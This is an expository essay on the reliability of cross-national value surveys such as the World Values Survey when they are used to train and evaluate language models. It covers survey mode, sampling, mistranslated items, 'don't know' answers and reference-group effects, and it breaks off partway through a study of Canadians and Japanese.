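Survey mode, meaning whether people answer face to face, by telephone, on paper or online, often varies between countries within one survey. In 2025, Pew telephoned people in Canada, Japan, South Korea and ten European countries, and visited people at home in Brazil, India, Nigeria and elsewhere. In Australia it used a standing panel, and 99% of respondents answered online. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports that Gallup interviewed people face to face in 93 countries and territories and by telephone in 46, and used a web questionnaire only in China. The WVS normally sends interviewers to people's homes, but its New Zealand team mailed questionnaires to people on the electoral roll.

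Mode also changes over time. Pew Research Center's *Survey Mode and Sample Design* lists Eastern Europe among the regions where Pew interviews people face to face, yet Pew interviewed Poles and Hungarians by telephone in 2025. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Pew conducted all its international interviews by telephone.

Changing the survey mode can alter a country's distribution of answers by changing who takes part, since telephone surveys exclude people without telephones. It may also change what the same person says, because respondents may be more candid on a web form than with an interviewer in their home. There is better evidence about who takes part. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that telephone surveys estimate basic population statistics more reliably when they recruit people from an earlier in-person sample than when they rely on random dialling or social media.

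To measure how survey mode affects answers, researchers would have to randomly assign people in one country to different modes and ask them the same questions. Pew's description of its modes includes no estimate of this effect, and its international data can't easily supply one, because Pew mostly telephones people in richer countries and visits people in poorer ones. A gap between Germans and Nigerians on a moral question therefore combines any difference in values with a mode effect of unknown size. Comparing years within a country doesn't isolate the effect either, because where Pew switched from visits to calls during the pandemic, the mode, the people it reached and their circumstances all changed at once.

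### How well the samples hold up

Survey organisations defend their designs as the best that local conditions allow. Pew Research Center says face-to-face interviews are the most reliable way to get a nationally representative sample in some countries, and it rejects opt-in online panels because it doubts they are representative. According to *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set*, by Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues, the WVS required national teams to document their sampling frame, each stage of selection and the chances of selection. Outsiders can find the gaps in Myanmar and Lebanon only because of this documentation.

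Many survey samples are good. According to the World Values Survey's description of its Guatemalan sample, the survey teams in Guatemala and Mexico included every region of their countries. *Multi-Project Assessments of Sample Quality in Cross-National Surveys* (Jabkowski, Cichocki and Kołczyńska, 2023) examined four survey projects, including the European Social Survey and Eurobarometer. It used internal criteria, which don't require census data. For example, about half the respondents from couples of a man and a woman should be women. About 75% of the samples showed no significant bias, though some were extremely biased. These projects work mainly in Europe, so the result doesn't show whether samples in poorer countries are as good.

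The most recent audit that includes the WVS gives it a very low score, mainly because the average wave covered only about 40 countries. Hadfield and Konya compared each survey's respondents with the world's population, divided into groups by country, gender and age. Their index is 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|, where p and q are again each group's shares of the sample and the population, and a perfect match scores 1. The WVS averaged 0.195 over seven waves, so about 80% of the sample would have had to shift to other groups to match the world's population. When they scored two regional surveys against only the countries that each covers, Afrobarometer reached 0.53 and Latinobarómetro 0.48. The low global score undermines the description of Wave 7 as globally representative, but it is little evidence of whether the wave's Mexican sample represents Mexicans.

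A harder test is whether two surveys of the same country agree. Glas and Kostenko compared 16 pairs of WVS and Arab Barometer surveys, all face to face and most from the same year or consecutive years. On trust in the police and two questions about equality between men and women, an average of 16–17% of respondents would have had to change their answers for the two distributions to match. On general trust the figure was 9%, even though the wording differed most on that item. Across the four questions, it was over 20% in Algeria, Kuwait and Lebanon in 2013–14, but under 10% in Iraq in 2013 and Lebanon in 2018. In the two closest pairs, the same company did the fieldwork for both surveys, so both could contain the same errors. That can't fully explain the agreement, since one company also did both surveys in Algeria and in Kuwait.

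Glas and Kostenko then weighted each pair of samples to have the same mix of gender, age, education, marital status and employment. If the samples differed because one had too many graduates or too few women, weighting should have narrowed the gap between them. The gap changed by less than one percentage point in 44 of 63 comparisons, shrank by more than that in 12, and grew in 7. So the usual weights could not have reconciled the surveys, and at least one survey in each conflicting pair must be wrong.

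## Translating survey questions and moral concepts

Even with a perfect sample, a survey team has to translate its questions into the respondents' languages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) reports that national WVS teams translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speak as their first, and that the latest wave had more than 50 translations. Speakers of smaller languages may have to answer in a second language. A better translator could correct some mistakes, but when a language has no word with the same range of meaning as the English one, even the best translation asks a slightly different question.

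### Mistranslated questions

In 2001, 99% of WVS respondents in Vietnam approved of army rule, but five years later only about a third did. Charles Kurzman, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, attributed the drop to translation in an article for Good Authority. The English item asks whether "having the army rule" is a good or bad way to govern the country. According to an expert on Vietnam whom Kurzman consulted, the 2001 questionnaire instead used a phrase meaning "the role of the military". Respondents could approve of that without wanting the army to govern, particularly in a country where the army stands for national liberation.

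Kurzman looked for other countries with extreme results, or with answers that had changed faster than values plausibly could, and then read the local questionnaires.

| Country | English item | Earlier local wording | Approved or chose it | Later local wording | Approved or chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 2001 and 2006 | Having the army rule | The role of the military | 99% | Not found | About a third |
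| Vietnam, 2001 and 2006 | A strong leader who ignores parliament and elections | The role of a leader | 99% | Not found | 9% |
| Vietnam, 2001 and 2006 | Experts, not government, make decisions | The role of experts in government decisions | 98% | Not found | 33% |
| Iran, 2000 and 2007 | Having the army rule | Strong government | Five sixths | Military government | About a third |
| Albania, 1998 and 2002 | Having the army rule | Having military rules | Five sixths | Having a military regime | One eighth |
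| Indonesia, 2001 and 2006 | Having the army rule | Having clear rules about the armed forces | 96% | The same without "clear" | 95% |
| Peru, 1996 and 2001 | Unselfishness as a quality for children to learn | Thinking of others, altruism | 16% | Solidarity | 50% |

Where the answers changed, they changed by 34 to 90 percentage points, far more than the sampling error of a typical national survey, which is under 3 points. The Iranian, Albanian and Peruvian cases are the best documented, because Kurzman had both wordings. For Vietnam he could not find the 2006 text and inferred from the answers that the team had corrected it. The Vietnamese item on democracy had the same form, "the role of a democratic political system", and approval was above 90% in both years. This does not show that the translation was sound, because nearly everyone in 2001 approved of the role of every system the interviewer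 named.

Looking for sudden changes in approval does not catch every mistranslation. Indonesia's approval rate barely moved because the later questionnaire still asked about military rules rather than military rule. A high figure can also be genuine. In Jordan, where the Arabic was a straightforward translation of "army rule", support was 59% in 2001 and 74% in 2007. Support in Pakistan fell from 40% in 1997 to 4% in 2001, either because the wording changed or because Pakistanis had lived through the 1999 coup. Kurzman couldn't tell which, as the local questionnaires did not appear to be online.

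Mistakes of this size can distort research that uses the data. Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel reported a weak correlation between countries' support for democracy and their political institutions, and noted that it existed only because of Vietnam. They suspected that the Vietnamese figures needed "a different interpretation" but kept them in the analysis. The mistranslation had produced a correlation that weakened their argument that other values matter more for institutions than support for democracy does.

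### Why errors last

According to IHSN, leaders of the 2001 Vietnamese survey repeatedly reviewed and edited the translation before approving it. Such editing can improve the Vietnamese wording even if no one compares it with the English.

The European Values Study used a stricter procedure for its 2017 questionnaire, which European Values Study's *The TRAPD method for survey translation* sets out. TRAPD stands for its five steps:

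1. **Translation.** Two or more translators each produce a draft independently.
2. **Review.** The translators and a reviewer compare the drafts and agree on a version.
3. **Adjudication.** An adjudicator, often the reviewer, checks this version against the master questionnaire and approves it.
4. **Pretest.** In many countries, the team tries the questionnaire on a small group and corrects it.
5. **Documentation.** The team records the drafts, the comments and the final choices.

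Independent drafts make careless slips easier to catch, because two people are unlikely to misread the same word in the same way. The European Social Survey has found several such slips. The University of Michigan's *Appendix C (Examples of Common Causes of Mistranslation)*, which draws on that survey's translation guidelines, reports that one country translated "wealthy" as if it were "healthy". Other countries copied the mistake when teams that shared the language consulted one another, so cooperation can spread errors as well as make wordings more alike.

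Repeated questions get less scrutiny. Most of the European questionnaire for 2017 repeated items from earlier waves, and for these the teams skipped the first step and began with the review. Liu and colleagues explain that the WVS likewise reuses a country's earlier translation of a repeated item, so that changes in the answers reflect changes in opinion rather than wording. This also preserves any mistake in the original translation. But correcting a mistake can make opinion seem to change, as in Albania, where the figures could be misread as a collapse in support for the army. A team could correct the translation and still compare waves by asking a random half of its sample the old question and the other half the new one, then using the difference in their answers to adjust the earlier waves.

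Kurzman's cases end in 2007, so it is unclear whether any of the suspect wordings remain in Wave 7, the wave developers mostly use for training. Indonesia's wording is the most likely to remain, because its 2006 questionnaire still contained the error and the reuse policy favours keeping the text.

Vietnam's Wave 7 answers to a neighbouring item don't settle the matter either. In 2019 and 2020, interviewers asked 1,200 people how essential it is to democracy that the army takes over when the government is incompetent, from 1 (not essential) to 10 (essential). By IHSN's figures, 18% chose 10 and 69% chose 6 or higher. The wording may have been faulty again, respondents may trust the army, or they may understand democracy differently from the people who wrote the question.

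### Words without an exact equivalent

The difficulty with "democracy" goes beyond Vietnam. Large majorities approve of democracy in almost every country in the WVS, including many that don't have it. Welzel and Kirsch (2017) suggest this is because popular notions of democracy vary substantially between countries. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, separates liberal notions, such as civil rights that protect people from the state, from authoritarian ones, such as people obeying their rulers or the army taking over. Claassen and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing and measuring support for democracy*, add that researchers believe the word itself draws uncritical approval.

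In *Knowledge production and the World Values Survey* (2015), the political scientist Åsa Lundgren argues that answers may not be comparable even when the question is translated correctly, because respondents live in different situations. She discusses the finding that over 60% of respondents in five Arab countries strongly agreed that democracy, whatever its problems, is better than any other form of government. No other region had a higher share. Inglehart and Pippa Norris called such support lip service, because many people in undemocratic countries who approve of democracy also approve of a strong leader who ignores elections. Lundgren replies with an example of two people who must each wait outdoors for an hour and may have either a blanket or a book. The one who waits at minus 20 degrees takes the blanket, but it doesn't follow that this person cares less about reading. Similarly, someone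 in an unstable state may endorse a strong leader because of their situation, without valuing democracy less.

*Can we Rate Public Support for Democracy in a Comparable Way?* (Ariely and Davidov, 2011) uses World Values Survey data from 2000 to test statistically whether the items in two scales of democratic attitudes relate to the underlying attitude in the same way across 36 countries. Such a test can flag an item that works differently in one country, but someone still has to read the questionnaire to find out whether the cause is the translation, the concept or the political situation.

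Answers to the trust item depend on how broad a group respondents have in mind when they read "most people". Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel compared these answers with answers about trust in particular groups, from family and neighbours to strangers and people of another nationality. In 41 of 51 countries, "most people" mainly meant people outside the respondent's own circle, which supports the usual reading of the item. The group was much narrower in Confucian countries, however, and some countries' trust rankings changed dramatically once the researchers adjusted for this. A Chinese and a Swedish respondent who both say that most people can be trusted may therefore have different ranges of people in mind. A translator can accidentally create the same problem, and the University of Michigan gives the example of a version of the European Social Survey's trust question that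 turned "people" into "strangers".

Words about religion carry assumptions that don't hold everywhere. The Japanese *shūkyō* and the Chinese *zongjiao* became the standard words for "religion" only in the nineteenth century, under Western influence, and they suggest an organised faith with doctrines and members. Someone who makes offerings to ancestors but doesn't belong to such a group may sincerely report having no religion. Translators of the WVS item on the importance of God must also choose a word for "God". In Chinese, Protestants use *Shangdi*, Catholics use *Tianzhu*, and *shen* covers gods and spirits in general. A respondent who venerates several deities would find it easier to give a high number if the interviewer said *shen*.

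In English, an act is "justifiable" if good reasons could defend it, so a person may think that lying is wrong and also that lying to protect a friend can be justified. A translator whose language lacks a close equivalent may have to choose among words nearer to "acceptable", "excusable" and "right", and a strict moralist could rate the same act differently under each. The Chinese word for "refugee", *nanmin*, may also be broader than the English one. It literally means people in distress, and can bring to mind people who lost their homes to a flood or an earthquake. A question about helping *nanmin* may therefore measure sympathy for disaster victims as well as attitudes to foreigners who seek asylum.

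The connotations of a single word can make a national score look odd. In one example from the University of Michigan, Spain's answers on loyalty in the European Values Study deviated from its other results. Researchers found that the Spanish word suggested sexual faithfulness. Kurzman describes Jon Mellon's study of nine translations of the WVS item about a society in which "ideas count more than money". The Polish and Russian versions used the word for "ideals", and the Chinese version used a word closer to "spirit". Mellon used large collections of internet text to show that these words have different associations from "ideas" in English. Kurzman leaves open whether these translations are errors, because "ideals" might capture a society less obsessed with money better than a literal translation would.

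### Separating language from culture

A gap between Polish and British answers may come from the translation or from real differences between the two populations. Researchers can separate these by giving similar people the same questions in different languages. The management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing did this with about 3,400 undergraduates in 24 countries, half of whom answered in English and half in their own language. Countries differed considerably less when students answered in English, both on cultural values and on questions about courses and ideal jobs. Students don't represent a whole country, but the result suggests that using English everywhere would hide some of the differences that value surveys are meant to find.

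Efrén Pérez and Margit Tavits randomly assigned bilingual people in Estonia to be interviewed in either Estonian, which has no grammatical gender, or Russian, which does. Those interviewed in Estonian gave more liberal answers about equality between men and women. Because the language was assigned at random, the difference can't be explained by different sorts of people choosing different languages. The experiment doesn't show which answer is closer to a person's real view, and there may be no single real view if each language brings different considerations to mind.

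*How Harmful are Survey Translations?* (Davidov and De Beuckelaer, 2010) compared pairs of countries, or language regions within them, using the 21 value portraits in the European Social Survey, which has rigorous translation procedures. The data came from about 17,000 respondents in each of two survey rounds. For each pair, the study tested whether at least two portraits per value worked alike in both places, so that people who held that value equally strongly would be expected to give the same answer. It covered 30 random pairs with different languages and 16 pairs with the same language, such as Germany and Austria.

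| Values that failed the test | Pairs with different languages | Pairs with the same language |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 73% (22 of 30) | 50% (8 of 16) |
| At least two | 33% (10 of 30) | 13% (2 of 16) |
| Three or more | 20% (6 of 30) | 0% (0 of 16) |

All three rows point towards a harmful effect of translation, though the numbers are small. The gap in the top row could be due to chance, especially as the same countries appear in several pairs. Davidov and De Beuckelaer acknowledge that countries which share a language tend to have other things in common, so culture may account for part of the difference. They cite an earlier study of employees in one multinational company that found little effect of culture beyond that of language, but it measured work climate rather than values.

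A shared language doesn't guarantee comparable answers, since half of the same-language country pairs failed the comparability test for at least one value. The English- and Dutch-speaking pairs passed on every value in both rounds, while the French- and German-speaking pairs almost never did. Austrian answers therefore can't safely stand in for German ones when tuning a model, even though both countries speak German.

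### The wording people answered and the wording models learn

A respondent in Hanoi hears a question in Vietnamese and chooses an answer, which the data file stores as a number under an English label. QoG's *Political system*, an entry in a database of political indicators, gives only the English wording of the army item in the merged IVS data. A developer who tunes a model by pairing the number with the English text adds a step that the survey teams never planned for, and trains the model on a question that the respondent may never have heard.

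Unless the archives have removed or recoded them, the Vietnamese answers of 2001 would enter training as near-unanimous support for "having the army rule". Under the KL loss that Cao and colleagues use, a model that put approval at 33%, the later and more believable figure, would have a loss of about 1.05 on this question for Vietnam, while a model that put it at 99% would have a loss of zero. Training would push the more accurate model towards the mistranslation. Testing on the same data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test would contain the same error.

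Cao and colleagues trained only on Wave 7, where the state of these items is uncertain. Their main experiments used the official English questions for all 65 countries. They also built a Chinese version of the dataset, using GLM-4, a language model, to translate questions missing from the official Chinese questionnaire. After training, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 0.816 with the Chinese questions and 0.823 with the English ones, and a second model scored 0.791 and 0.801. Cao and colleagues conclude that the models have limited sensitivity to language in this task. But WVS teams interviewed Egyptians in Arabic and Mexicans in Spanish, so neither group heard the English or Chinese text. The similar scores show that a model can learn to reproduce the survey percentages from either text, but this comparison can't test whether either text matches the questions respondents answered.

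PLURAL's training examples are all in English. Agarwal and colleagues argue that models can be fluent in a language yet culturally misaligned, and that using a single language reduces superficial variation and so isolates values. The argument is reasonable for the advice that the model learns to write, but using English doesn't correct changes in meaning between the interview and the data file. If a Peruvian parent chose "solidarity" as a quality for children and the data file records "unselfishness", the language model that invents the situations will write about unselfishness. A parent who wanted a child to stand with fellow workers might then be represented by advice to put one's own wishes last. The mistake would also be harder to spot in fluent advice than in a table of percentages.

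Machine translation can add errors of its own. *PALMs* (2026) trains models on which chatbot replies people in five countries prefer, using data from a separate project rather than a value survey. To keep language from confounding the comparison, it uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, to translate the Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian examples into English. India alone supplies 192,696 training pairs, so nobody is likely to check each translation as a TRAPD team would check each survey question.

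Some researchers ask models survey questions in the language of the original interviews. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) tested 94 questions in 21 combinations of country and language, so the model read the Swahili version of a question when answering for Kenyans interviewed in Swahili. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* covers 13 countries and seven interview languages, though it uses only Hindi for India, where many people speak other languages. Durmus and colleagues had found that translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring their model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

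Liu and colleagues got a different result with the official translations. They gave eight models 144 WVS questions and asked each to state what percentage of people would choose each option. Across ten countries and three ways of prompting, switching from English to the local language brought the model's estimates closer to the country's answers in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. The gains were modest. With no country named in the prompt, average similarity rose from 0.812 to 0.837 for China and from 0.841 to 0.861 for Germany, where 1 is a perfect match. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the survey's wording, because a model prompted in German may also draw more on what Germans have written.

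Training on local wordings would also turn mistranslated items into accurate records of the questions respondents were asked. If the Vietnamese answers of 2001 were paired with the Vietnamese question, the model would learn that 99% approved of the role of the military, which is what those respondents said. The WVS makes this possible for many countries by publishing most of its local questionnaires, whereas Kurzman complained that Pew and the Gallup World Poll did not make theirs widely available. Pew's questions are among the tests in *PALMs* and make up most of GlobalOpinionQA. A developer who relies on them needs the local texts to know whether a model that disagrees with a country's respondents is wrong about them or is answering a different question.

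## "Don't know" answers and opinions formed on the spot

A respondent can understand a well-translated question and still have no opinion on it. Many such people answer anyway, and the data file records their answers like any others. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes, and disagree about how common they are and whether interviewers should make it easier to say "don't know".

### Converse's panel

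In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that non-attitudes were widespread. He used a survey in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

Some of these people might have changed their minds, but the correlations don't fit a gradual drift in opinion. According to *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981), a review of the debate from the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago, answers given four years apart, in 1956 and 1960, were typically as strongly correlated as answers given two years apart. If opinions had been drifting, a correlation of 0.4 over two years would have fallen to about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 over four.

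Converse proposed instead that some people have fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random. Under this model, 6 of the 20 people would have real opinions and half of the other 14 would match their earlier answer by luck, so 13 would give the same answer both times. The model fitted one item almost perfectly, which asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of people had real opinions on it. The model fitted the other items less closely, so he allowed for a small group who had really changed their minds.

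Random answers distort a national distribution. If 30% of a country have an opinion and split 90–10 in favour, while the other 70% split 50–50 by chance, the survey reports 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62% in favour. A model tuned to that figure would learn that the country is divided, although 90% of the people with an opinion agree.

### Measurement error or mixed feelings

Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews in 1975 and attributed the unstable answers to vague questions. If each person has a stable attitude and a vague question adds fresh noise every time, the correlation between any two interviews equals the reliability of the item. An item with a reliability of 0.64 would show a correlation of 0.64 after both two and four years. Converse's flat correlations therefore fit Achen's explanation as well as Converse's. Robert Erikson also rejected a literal reading of Converse's model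 after another reanalysis in 1979.

Converse found that respondents who had spontaneously shown concern about an issue elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers on it than others did. Since the same questions worked for these respondents, this is evidence that bad questions alone do not explain the unstable answers. Smith concluded that people probably range from having no attitude, through weak and shifting ones, to firm ones, and that Converse's division into two groups obscures this continuum.

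John Zaller and Stanley Feldman later gave a third explanation. They argued that most people hold several partly conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind at the time. Someone with seven reasons to support a policy and three to oppose it might support it in 70% of interviews. This person's answers are unstable but still meaningful, though an earlier question or a change of wording could bring different reasons to mind.

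Which of these explanations is right matters for survey tuning. If Achen is right, the national average is roughly correct but the spread is too wide. If Converse is right, the average is wrong too. On Zaller and Feldman's account, the distribution does reflect how people think, but only when they are asked in that way and in that order. WVS data can't show which explanation is right, because its teams normally draw new respondents for each wave.

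The problem is probably smaller for questions about family and religion than for questions about foreign policy. Most of Converse's less stable items concerned foreign policy, while opinions about familiar social groups were steadier and party loyalty was steadier still. Nearly all adults everywhere have thought about divorce. GlobalOpinionQA is probably more affected than the WVS because it leans towards current affairs.

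### Laws that did not exist

George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati looked for non-attitudes more directly, by asking people about a law the researchers had invented. Smith reports that 33% of respondents in a survey of the Cincinnati area took a side on this "Public Affairs Act". Bishop called such answers "pseudo-opinions", according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati news item about his work. When the researchers added the option of saying one hadn't thought much about the issue, the share giving an opinion fell from 24% to 4% in one experiment, HuffPost reported when it repeated the study.

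Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about real but extremely obscure bills, and 26–31% gave an opinion. These opinions were not random. Many respondents guessed from the name of the Monetary Control Act, a bank regulation bill, that it would curb inflation. They supported it for that reason, so their answers expressed a real preference about inflation rather than about bank regulation.

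In HuffPost's 2013 repeat, run online with the polling firm YouGov, 15% gave an opinion on repealing the invented act when the question named no politician. When respondents were told that President Obama wanted to repeal it, 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. When they were told that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans.

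Opinions formed on the spot could produce differences between countries in a cross-national survey. If people in one country generally trust the government and people in another don't, their answers about an unfamiliar institution will differ even if nobody in either country has heard of it. A model aligned to these answers would learn this as a difference in opinion about the institution.

It is hard to predict who will form an opinion on the spot. Earlier American research found that mostly less educated people did so. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious Issues Revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public also gave opinions on policy issues that didn't exist, but the pattern by education was different. Weighting a sample by education may therefore do little to correct for these answers.

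### Offering "no opinion"

Schuman and Presser also asked some respondents a question with an explicit "don't know" option and others the same question without it. Offering the option typically raised the share who answered "don't know" by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a similar test in the 1978 General Social Survey, an American survey, the share who gave no position on a scale from liberal to conservative was 4.7% when interviewers didn't mention "don't know" and 22.4% when they did.

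WVS interviewers accept "don't know" as an answer but don't offer it, so a low "don't know" rate is weak evidence that nearly everyone had an opinion.

The psychologist Jon Krosnick argued against offering a "no opinion" option. In his view, many respondents satisfice, doing just enough to get through the interview, and the option lets them avoid working out what they think. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) tested this in *The Impact of “No Opinion” Response Options on Data Quality*, using face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990. They found that offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality.

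Their conclusion became conventional wisdom, according to *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), which calls for a reassessment. *Scale sensitive response behavior* also describes continuing disagreement over whether a "don't know" option affects data quality. Krosnick's argument is strongest where people could form a view with a little thought, such as whether children should learn obedience. It does not help with questions about a law that doesn't exist, because more thought can only produce a better guess.

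Some people who answer "don't know" have no opinion, while others are torn between two views. In a 1956 American election survey that recorded the two groups separately, about 60% of the people who didn't take a side had no opinion and 34% were ambivalent. Among Taiwanese women asked about abortion, 75.5% of the "don't know" answers fitted a middle position on the scale. People may also answer "don't know" because they are shy, in a hurry or, on some subjects, afraid. Dropping all these people from the data removes moderates along with those who have no opinion.

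### What the datasets do with these answers

AI researchers handle "don't know" in different ways. GlobalOpinionQA keeps it as an answer option in at least some items, including a Pew question about whether men make better business executives and a WVS question about giving jobs to natives before immigrants. Cao and colleagues excluded options such as "not applicable" and "refuse to answer" because respondents rarely chose them. Their examples don't include "don't know", but in their row on Andorrans' interest in politics, the four answer shares add up to 100%, which leaves no share for "don't know".

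The invented item from the section on sampling, on which 51% of an unbalanced sample agreed, shows how much dropping these answers can matter. Suppose that 29% of the sample disagreed and 20% said "don't know". Dropping the last group and rescaling the others to 100%, which statisticians call renormalising, gives 51 / 80 = 64% in agreement. Renormalising amounts to assuming that the undecided would have split in the same proportions as everyone else, and other assumptions give other results:

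| Treatment of the 20% | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them as a separate answer | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| Drop them and renormalise | 64% | 36% | – |
| Assume they would split evenly | 61% | 39% | – |
| Assume they would all disagree | 51% | 49% | – |
| Assume they would all agree | 71% | 29% | – |

Dropping these answers can also make a representative sample unrepresentative. Suppose that half of the sample are women, and that 30% of the women and 10% of the men said "don't know". Women would then give only 44% of the remaining answers. A developer who renormalises without reweighting would give men's opinions more influence than the survey team intended.

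The claim that "don't know" answers are infrequent matters most for individual countries and items. If a share d of respondents say "don't know", dropping them multiplies every other share by 1 / (1 − d). An option chosen by half the sample then rises by 0.5 percentage points when d is 1%, 2.6 points when it is 5% and 12.5 points when it is 20%. The sampling margin for 1,200 people is 2.8 points, so when d is above about 5%, infrequency is no longer a good reason to ignore these answers.

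A low overall rate of "don't know" answers can hide high rates in some countries and on some items. If the rate on an item were 1% in 60 countries and 27% in 5, the average over all 65 would be only 3%. In American surveys, people nearly always answer questions about their own happiness or family life, but fail to answer more often when a question requires specific knowledge. Rates on a WVS item about political systems could therefore be much higher than on one about the family. Developers can calculate these rates because the WVS data file codes "don't know" and "no answer" separately. Breaking the rates down by sex, schooling and place of residence would show whose opinions the training data leave out.

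The choice also affects scores. Suppose a model perfectly learned the renormalised figures for the invented item, 64% and 36%, and a researcher tested it against the version that keeps the 20%. The JS distance would be 0.33, so the model's similarity to the country would be 0.67, even though both sets of figures come from the same respondents.

### Forced choice in models

Researchers force models to choose as well. Cao and colleagues' prompt includes "If had to select one of the options", and a model that would normally decline to answer still gets a score. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model about sex between unmarried adults, it answered "Depends on the situation" and added that it had no personal beliefs. A method that records only the probabilities of the options would miss that statement.

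Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, tested how much the format matters. They put ten WVS items to five models, which had to answer as a married, educated man of 52 from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. They used four formats: the original options, the options in reverse order, an open question that demanded a clear stance, and an open question that invited the model to express itself freely. For the open formats, GPT-4o converted each reply into a survey answer. A score of 100 means that a model's answers all matched the country's, and near misses earn partial credit. These results are from English prompts:

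| Model and country | Original options | Reversed options | Clear stance | Free reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Bangladesh | 85.0 | 61.9 | 81.9 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Germany | 89.4 | 74.7 | 62.0 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.3, United States | 46.7 | 45.6 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Mistral Large 2, Bangladesh | 56.7 | 75.6 | 80.6 | 73.9 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match cultures better when they can answer freely. Their results support this for Llama and Mistral, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did best with the original options. It is safer to conclude that scores depend heavily on format, since reversing the options lowered GPT-4o's score by 23 points. With only ten items, a few changed answers can shift a score substantially.

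The open formats also change the question. WVS respondents rate how justifiable abortion is from 1 to 10, while the open version asks the model what it thinks of the claim that abortion is always justifiable. Someone who would choose 6 on that scale could firmly reject that claim. The Bengali results also seem to contain a copying mistake. For all five models, the scores in the last three formats repeat the English scores from the previous column, so they don't provide evidence about prompting in Bengali.

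Kabir and colleagues could classify every answer in the two closed formats. In the open formats, 4.75–7% of the answers for Germany and the United States matched no survey option, often because the model replied that, as an AI, it had no opinion. All the answers for Bangladesh matched an option. These refusals differ from a human "don't know" because developers train assistants to avoid taking sides. A refusal is therefore evidence about that training, not about whether Germans have an opinion.

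### When a country has no view

Whether a model should learn to answer "don't know" depends on the model's purpose. A model that simulates a survey should reproduce these answers, and its input should specify whether interviewers offer the option, because that choice alone can change the "don't know" rate by 20 percentage points or more. An auditor can report the "don't know" rate next to the similarity score, and calculate the score with and without those answers.

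Copying a country's rate of "don't know" answers would make little sense for an assistant. If 20% of a country have no opinion on a trade agreement, a model that declines to discuss it one time in five doesn't help users. People without an opinion may be asking because they want to form one, and ambivalent people may want to hear both sides. A high rate is better treated as a reason not to give the model a national position on that item.

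Training on individual answers makes it easy to mistake an opinion invented during the interview for one the respondent already held. If a respondent picked a number just to be polite, the language model that turns answers into advice for a dataset like PLURAL will still write confident advice based on it, and the advice will not show that the answer was only a courtesy.

Keeping "don't know" answers in the data accounts only for people who admitted having no opinion. To estimate how many others had no opinion but answered anyway, a survey team could offer a "don't know" option to a random half of its sample and compare the two halves. The difference would overstate that number because, as Krosnick warned, some people who have an opinion would choose "don't know" to save effort, which is called satisficing. Even so, an item that lost a quarter of its answers when the option was offered would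 be a poor target for training.

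## The reference-group effect in self-reported values

Even respondents with clear opinions need a standard to judge by, and when asked whether they are hard-working or obedient, they tend to compare themselves with the people around them. In a country where nearly everyone works hard, a hard worker seems ordinary, so self-ratings don't reflect the trait that the whole society shares. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect, and it can shrink or even reverse measured differences between countries.

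### How a national difference disappears

*What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) illustrates the effect with height. (A Likert scale has graded answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".) If men average 5 feet 8 inches in one country and 6 feet in another, a man of 5 feet 9 in the first will probably feel a little tall, while a man of 5 feet 11 in the second will feel a little short.

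The same thing can happen to national averages. Suppose that people work 48 hours a week on average in country A and 40 in country B, and that a survey asks them how hard-working they are, from 1 to 5. Respondents answer 3 if their hours equal the standard they have in mind, and go up or down one point for every 4 hours above or below it. The gap between the national averages is then

gap in answers = (gap in hours − gap in standards) / 4

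| Standard that respondents use | Average answer in A | Average answer in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 hours in both countries | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 46 hours in A, 42 in B | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Their own country's average, 48 and 40 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| An ideal of 52 hours in A, 40 in B | 2 | 3 | −1 |

In the third row, someone who works 44 hours answers 2 in country A and 4 in country B. The ranking reverses, as in the last row, only if the two countries' standards differ by more than their behaviour does.

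Such scales still rank people correctly when those people share a standard, so Heine and colleagues consider the scales safest for comparisons within a group. But groups within one country can also have different standards. Heine and colleagues mention a study in which 35-year-olds and 80-year-olds rated their health about equally.

### Three studies of Canadians and Japanese

Psychologists widely expected East Asians to be more collectivist than North Americans, meaning readier to put a group's goals before their own. But when Heine and colleagues collected 76 published questionnaire comparisons, made with 21 different measures, 42 pointed in the expected direction and 34 in the other, close to what chance would produce.

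In the first study, the researchers asked 14 academics who specialised in Japan, none of them psychologists, whether each of 23 statements from a common questionnaire was more typical of Japanese or of North Americans. On every statement, most of the experts gave the expected answer. Agreement was above 95% on 16 statements, and the researchers used only these from then on.

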